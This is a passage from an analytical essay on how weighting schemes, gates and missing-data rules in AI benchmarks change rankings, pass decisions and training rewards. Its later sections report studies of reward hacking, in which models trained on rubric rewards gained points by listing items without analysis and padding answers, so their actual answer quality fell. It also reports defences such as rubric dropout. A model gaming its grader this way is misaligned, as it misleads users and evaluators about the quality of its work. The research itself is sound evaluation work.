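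A change in weights might be more worrying if it affects a whole group of writers than if it swaps two neighbours in a ranking. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed marks for 30 Korean essays, six by students and six by each of four language models. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature marked each essay on 16 criteria. Content carried 40 points, organisation 10 and expression 50. The models' essays averaged 71.8 and the students' 53.4.

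The students stayed last whether Park and Han weighted all 16 criteria equally or the three dimensions equally. But weighting the dimensions equally moved Solar from 1.8 points behind Llama3.1 to 0.3 points ahead.

Every model beat the students on all three dimensions, so only a change to the weights of the criteria within them could have put the students ahead. The students had the highest averages for natural Korean phrasing and creative content, where they scored 4.4 out of 10 compared with 1.4 for the models. If the other criteria kept their proportions, creative content would need about 44% of the points, instead of 10%, to bring the students level with the models' average.

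That margin is wide enough to make the result convincing for most uses of this rubric. But the organizers of a writing competition might well want creativity to count for half, and they would then reach the opposite conclusion from the same marks. They would also need better marking, because the three readers agreed poorly on creativity.

### What the tests left out

The tests can miss reversals when they leave out weights on one side of the published scheme. Asthana and colleagues tried only schemes that lower the weight of the checks. In Liu and Ren's test, every rule that mixed the three measures gave the shift in meaning a weight of at least 0.20. If the other two weights keep their published ratio, Gemma overtakes DeepSeek once that weight falls below about 0.17. DeepSeek's lead comes entirely from this measure, which Liu and Ren think they calculated from the wrong pair of questions,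 so a weight of 0.1 would have been natural to try.

The alternative weights may also be too similar. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents took part in ten online psychology experiments through a web browser. Fixed statistical rules score each session at three levels, without a model judge.

| Level | What it measures | Published weight |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The share of five checks passed, such as whether the agent reached the end | 0.15 |
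| Accuracy | How well the agent did compared with people, with 0.5 for matching the average person | 0.35 |
| Signatures | Whether the data show patterns typical of people, such as cooperating after an opponent cooperates | 0.50 |

Fernandez and colleagues gave a signature 1 if the pattern was statistically significant, 0.5 if it only pointed in the right direction, and 0 otherwise. Four inexpensive models did each experiment ten times, for 400 sessions in total. Three other scoring schemes ranked the models in the same order.

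| Model | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | Signatures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 36.1 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 | 26.4 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 22.8 |

The published weights are exactly halfway between those of the second and third schemes. A weighted total changes linearly with the weights, so a model that leads under both of those schemes must also lead under the published weights. (The relationship is very slightly nonlinear in two experiments, which have no accuracy score and pass its weight to the other levels.) The column for the published weights therefore adds almost nothing to the next two. No scheme gives completion more than 0.20 or accuracy more than 0.40, so a reader who cares mainly about accuracy can't learn from this test whether the ranking would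 hold.

A sensitivity test may also leave out the comparison that readers care about most. *StoreBench* reports as part of its main finding that human experts outscored every model, with 0.708 against 0.700 for DeepSeek, but its sensitivity test leaves out the experts. They lead DeepSeek by 0.092 on reliability and trail by 0.015 on business, so moving about 0.074 of weight from reliability to business produces a tie. Under the business-only weighting, which Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried on the models, DeepSeek beats the experts by 0.614 to 0.599. The ranking of the models is stable, but the claim that experts outscore every model depends on the weights.

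The weights also affect the order at the bottom of the *CogArena* ranking. As a chance baseline, Fernandez and colleagues ran a script that presses random valid keys. The script finishes every experiment, so it gets full marks for completion and scores 31.3 in total, above Qwen3's 26.4. On signatures alone, Qwen3 scores higher, 22.8 to 18.4. Whether Qwen3 performs better than random key presses therefore depends on how much credit an agent deserves for finishing.

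The small number of systems also limits these tests. Three agents form only three pairs, and four models form six. When the components are strongly correlated, as the checks and expert marks are in the consulting benchmark, a small group of systems can easily rank in the same order on every component, but a system added later may not fit that order.

### Weights compared with gates and missing data

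Readers tend to question the weights first because evaluators usually publish them as explicit numbers. In several of these benchmarks, a rule that gets less attention has a larger effect than the weights. The table compares the gap between two competitors under the published score, under every reweighting tried, and after a change in one other rule. Positive numbers mean the first-named competitor leads, and all gaps are on a 100-point scale.

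| Comparison | Published gap | Range under the reweightings | Gap after another change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude, consulting benchmark | 22.9 | 22.3 to 23.1 | 11.3, without the gate |
| GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3, *CogArena* | 9.7 | 7.6 to 10.1 | −2.6, without the sessions that had too little data |
| Human experts and DeepSeek, *StoreBench* | 0.8 | −1.5 to 2.9 | −4.4, counting the first completed attempt |

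In Asthana and colleagues' reweighting table for consulting, the first row gives totals without the gate and the other rows give totals with it. Nearly all of Claude's drop from 50.2 in the first row to 38.9 in the row where the checks' weight is 0.35 comes from the gate, because Claude's strict total under equal weights is already 38.5.

In *CogArena*, many sessions ended before the agent had produced enough data to test for most of the signatures. The main ranking includes those sessions as scored. When the averages include only sessions in which at least half of the signature weight was testable, Qwen3 rises from 26.4 to 48.3 and overtakes GPT-5.4-nano. This second ranking is also less stable when the weights change, because Qwen3 moves up another place, to second, when only signatures count.

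The first average is closer to what a user gets from starting a session, and the second describes how the agent behaves when a session produces enough data. But the second compares models on different mixes of experiments. Only 41 of Qwen3's 100 sessions qualified, and three of the ten experiments had no qualifying sessions. Fernandez and colleagues use the first average for the leaderboard, which prevents a model from gaining by abandoning sessions it would do badly in.

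In the *StoreBench* comparison, whether the human experts outscore DeepSeek depends on which attempts are counted. Each human score is for one attempt at one version of a scenario, and in three of the 33 cases a later attempt replaced an earlier completed one. Two of these were retries after coaching, and the third followed a technical fault. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average from 0.708 to 0.656, below DeepSeek's 0.700. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report both human averages and note that the models' scores are averages of three attempts, without any such selection. The replaced attempts are a stronger reason than the weights to doubt that the experts did better.

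The bound explains why reweighting often changes a total less than a gate or a missing-data rule does. Moving 0.1 of weight between two sub-scores that differ by 0.2 changes the total by 0.02, while a gate can reduce the whole total to zero. A missing-data rule can replace a zero with a high score or leave out an entire group of tasks.

Sometimes the weights have the larger influence, though. In the Korean essays, 47 of the 1,440 marks fell between two levels that the rubric defines. Park and Han moved all of them down to the nearest defined level, then all of them up, and no group's average changed by more than 1.6 points. Reweighting changed the averages by up to 5.9 points. Similarly, Fernandez and colleagues tried three other ways to grade a signature, including a continuous scale, and the models kept their order.

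The weights given to different tasks can change a ranking even when the weights within each task can't. In the consulting benchmark, no split between checks and expert marks puts Claude ahead of o3. But on the 13 tasks that require an agent to work out quantities nobody has listed, Claude's average strict total was 65.0 and o3's was 46.7. If those tasks made up nearly two thirds of a client's work, instead of 19%, Claude would tie with o3. For log statements, the choice of tasks changed the top of the ranking. When Zhong and colleagues removed statements from finished code and asked the models to restore them, Gemini and Claude held the first two places in every language and under all 512 weightings. The two models no longer held those places in every language when the task was to predict statements that developers had added in real revisions.

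If an evaluator publishes the average sub-scores, readers can check most of this themselves. They can set aside the pairs in which one system dominates and calculate the reversal point for each of the others. It is most useful to compare that point with the range of weights the experts chose. If every expert had given the checks a weight between 0.48 and 0.55 and kept the other two weights in proportion, A would lead whichever expert's weights were used. The panel's two experts chose 0.7 and 0.3, which are much too far apart for A to lead under both.

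## Using the total to compare, approve and train systems

The client may use the total to choose between A and B, or to decide whether a memo is good enough to use. A client that also builds AI systems can use it as a reward in training. The importance of the disagreement between the panel's two experts depends on which of these uses the client has in mind.

### What each use demands of the weights

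A ranking depends only on the differences between systems, so a judge's leniency doesn't affect it if it is the same for all of them. To compare two systems, we mainly need weights that correctly set how large a gain on the judge's score or the human mark makes up for a loss on the checks.

Approval depends on how high each total is. Suppose the client accepts memos that score at least 0.72. A passes with 0.730 and B fails with 0.715. If the experts move 0.05 of weight from the checks to the human mark, A drops to 0.710 and B stays at 0.715, so B now ranks first but neither passes. Lenient marking that does no harm in a ranking can also let bad work pass. The client may need minimum marks as well, because a memo with an unacceptable fault can still have a total high enough to pass.

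Training is the most demanding use of the total. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training process makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The weights determine how much reward the model gets for meeting each criterion, and it gets none for a quality that the rubric leaves out. A leaderboard only has to rank work that systems already produce, but a reward also has to rank answers that nobody imagined when writing the rubric. The reward also gives no reason to prefer any answer when all of them score the same. Late in one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts.

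### The dispute over a single number

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to merge indicators. Supporters argue that people need a ranking to make decisions. A buyer who can afford only one system will combine ten sub-scores somehow, probably without stating the weights, which means nobody else can criticise them.

They also argue that people pay attention to a headline figure. The economist Amartya Sen was once a leading critic of merging indicators. He changed his position because the Human Development Index attracted attention and debate, a success he said separate indicators would not have achieved. This is good evidence that a single number gets noticed, but it doesn't show that the weights were right. Critics have attacked the index's method as arbitrary since its creation.

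Opponents reply that users need different weights and that a total hides the component scores behind it. A memo that scores 0.73 on all three components has the same total as A's memo, which scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, but a client might accept the first and send A's back. Publishing the sub-scores beside the total addresses most of these objections. Readers can still look only at the total, though, so the choice of what goes into it still matters.

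*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports separate headline scores for its 80 software tasks, 70 web tasks, 50 office tasks and 60 security tasks, with no overall average. The software headline score is based only on hidden tests. A model judge also grades the code, but its score is reported only for reference because a judge may favour certain styles of output, or models from its own family, and the team has not measured how much.

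On office tasks, the total combines a score from fixed rules with a judge's score. The team sets the rules' weight for each task in advance, between 0.70 and 0.95, so if the judge overrates a piece of work by 0.10, the task's score rises by only 0.005 to 0.03. The judge can't change a rule's result, and the two scores remain available separately.

The software policy has a drawback, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The team also can't apply the policy to every kind of task. Model judges grade 724 of the 786 items for web tasks, so the bias that the team keeps out of one headline score could still affect another.

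Cai and colleagues omit an overall average because the four parts use different scoring methods, so a point in one is not comparable with a point in another. Their results for CodeBuddy Code, one of the two software frameworks they tested, illustrate the problem. The last column is a plain average that they did not publish.

| | Software | Web | Office | Security | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
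| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 68.1 | 82.4 | 64.4 | 72.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.5 | 67.4 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.9 | 61.1 | 82.0 | 64.4 | 70.1 |

Claude Opus 4.8 leads on software, web and office tasks, but GLM-5.2 would have the highest average because of its 12-point lead on security. With the other framework (Claude Code), GPT-5.5 would have the highest average despite leading only on office tasks. For a buyer who needs web pages, the web score is more useful than either average.

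### Where points are cheapest

Developers may also use headline scores to decide what to improve. Suppose a developer has 20 days to improve an agent that meets none of four criteria for the shipping memo.

| Criterion | Weight | Days of work | Points per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation follows from the figures | 0.40 | 20 | 0.02 |
| The fuel cost uses the live price | 0.30 | 10 | 0.03 |
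| The memo lists the main risks | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| The memo has a summary table | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The developer scores 0.60 by meeting the last three criteria in 13 days, but only 0.40 by spending all 20 days on the recommendation. The developer therefore does no work on the recommendation, even though it is the most important criterion. A developer with this budget would choose it only if it carried more than half of the total weight.

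This is a fault only if the weights don't match what the client wants. If a list of risks is worth half as much as a sound recommendation and takes a tenth of the time, the developer is right to start with the list. But a list of risks may be worth very little to a client whose memo recommends the wrong contract. In that case, a gate on the recommendation reflects the client's needs better than any set of weights.

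### A model of the best weights

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask which weights a benchmark should use when an AI lab responds to them. They adapt an economic model of an employer who rewards several kinds of work but can measure each only imperfectly. The basic version makes four assumptions:

- The lab's expected score on each item rises in proportion to its effort, and random noise with a normal distribution is added to it.
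- The cost of effort rises with its square, so each further improvement costs more than the last.
- The lab wants a high total but dislikes risk, to a degree r.
- Society gains a fixed value w from each point on an item, whatever the other scores are.

Take a single item with weight v, noise variance s and improvability x, which is high when effort is cheap and effective. The lab's best response raises the expected score by xv. This is worth wxv to society, costs the lab ½xv² in effort, and exposes it to a risk that it counts as a cost of ½rsv². The weight that makes the value minus both costs as large as possible is

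v* = xw / (x + rs).

For many items, the formula becomes

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw,

where v* and w are now lists of weights and values, Σ describes the noise, and M describes how a weight on one item raises the scores on all of them. M is needed because one activity, such as training on more data, can improve several items at once.

If there is no noise, or the lab doesn't mind risk, the best weight in the single-item formula is the item's value. Otherwise, noise lowers the weight, most of all for items that are hard to improve. In this model, then, difficulty is not a reason to raise a criterion's weight.

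Suppose the experts weighted A and B by their true value to the client, and the three components are independent. The figures below for improvability and noise are invented.

| Component | Value w | Improvability x | Noise times risk aversion, rs | Best weight v* | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.595 |
| Model judge | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.286 |
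| Human expert | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.119 |

The judge and the human mark are equally noisy here, but the human mark loses far more weight because it is harder to improve. (The model's weights needn't sum to 1, since their size also determines how strongly the lab responds.)

Haupt and colleagues then relax the assumptions. If effort has curved effects and costs, the best weights still satisfy an equation of the same form, but M depends on the weights and the equation may have several solutions. If two labs compete for a prize, the formula has the same form, but a constant that depends on the contest replaces r. With a large enough prize, that constant is negative, and for independent items the formula then gives more weight to noisier ones. Since a leaderboard resembles a contest, it is unclear whether evaluators should lower or raise the weights of noisy items.

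The paper estimates value, improvability and noise separately for questions in OLMES, a collection of standard multiple-choice tests, but it does not calculate the best weights for a real benchmark. To estimate improvability, the researchers used a family of models with 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The cheapest way to improve a question was training on example answers for 50.3% of questions, reinforcement learning for 35.4%, and more initial training on text for 14.3%. Questions in the last group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the first. Haupt and colleagues think equal weights would lead labs to focus on the questions that are cheapest to improve. By their own formula, that is a distortion only if equal weights do not reflect the questions' value or their differences in noise.

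The estimates of value come from 1,500 workers, who rated how much they want AI to automate various tasks and how much human involvement they want to keep. A language model linked each question to the five most relevant work activities, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The table shows how closely the ranking of questions by value matched the original ranking after various changes. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

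| Change | Value based on automation | Value based on assisting people |
|---|---|---|
| Four activities per question | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Three activities per question | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Average ratings instead of the share of high ratings | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| A different language model as judge | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights for the five activities | 0.33 | 0.88 |

Weighting the activities equally produces a largely different ranking of questions by the value of automating them. The formula helps show how noise and cost interact, but it needs the values as an input, which are the hardest part to establish.

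The model also assumes that every rise in a score is a real improvement, so it leaves out cases where a lab gains points by pleasing the grader without improving its system.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A model trained on a weighted total can learn to raise its score while giving worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria as its reward. Its coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

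The researchers could see the cause before training began. They edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed.

| Edit | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than rewording did, and mentioning one extra item more than made up for it.

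Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped, with scores of 27.1 and 25.3 on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9. Giving a single overall grade for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Letting some criteria make up for others seems to explain part of the damage, but both scores are still far below the original model's 54.1. That figure somewhat overstates the original model's quality, because its cautious answers missed most of the detailed requirements.

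*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly marked as met early in training, and 65% later. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the better judge, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

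A total can also rise while one of its parts falls. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that scores for conciseness declined during training on general conversation while the total kept rising, because other qualities had more criteria and more weight. When they instead standardised each quality's score across the answers to a prompt and averaged the qualities equally, the total rose at about the same rate, but late in training the average score on Arena-Hard, a separate test of conversation, was 72.5 instead of 67.4. This qualifies the finding that new weights don't help, since changing the influence of whole groups of criteria did help here.

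Training on a total doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of reward raised the appropriateness score for writing by 16.0 points, and both judges preferred the trained model's writing. Training on science rubrics also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA, a science test with known answers, by 3.6 points. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that a model trained on its generated rubrics did better on physician-written criteria for 500 new prompts than one trained on a rival set. But the same judge model graded the training and the test, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

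Most of this evidence comes from training small models, and other models graded their work except on tests with known answers. Human graders might find a larger or smaller decline. Still, the pattern recurs with different judges and rubrics, so a rising training score is poor evidence of better answers.

### Hiding, changing and fixing the scoring rules

Hiding a rubric protects a benchmark better than it protects a training reward. In the training runs above, only the judge saw the rubric, but the models learned from their scores what it rewarded. Developers who submit to a benchmark a few times a year get much less feedback. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks or the weights. Cai and colleagues hide their tests from an agent while it works but publish everything, including the solutions. They accept that future models may train on the published tasks, and plan to replace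 tasks in later versions. An evaluator could also publish the components and weights but hold back some criteria, then check whether the public and private scores rise together.

Changing the criteria makes any single one harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. On science questions, a stronger judge gave an average score of 57.4 late in training when they dropped about half the criteria, and 50.4 when they dropped none. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Random omission can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *CARE* (2026) describes a method that rewrites faulty criteria and adds missing ones during training, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one that repairs criteria before training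 starts, but both take more work. On a leaderboard, old and new scores can't be compared after any change to the criteria unless the evaluator regrades every system.

For a ranking, it is better to set the weights before anyone sees the sub-scores. An evaluator who knows two systems' results can make either one win with weights that sound reasonable. But setting the weights early may leave the evaluator stuck with a bad choice, for example if the model judge turns out to be unreliable. Publishing the planned result first, with a corrected one beside it, keeps most of the benefit. Setting the weights early doesn't make them right, however, and developers can still report only the benchmarks that favour them.

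A fixed rubric makes leaderboard scores comparable over time, but in training it gives the model a stable target to exploit. A team that trains on a rubric should therefore rank the resulting model with different criteria, and preferably with a different judge.
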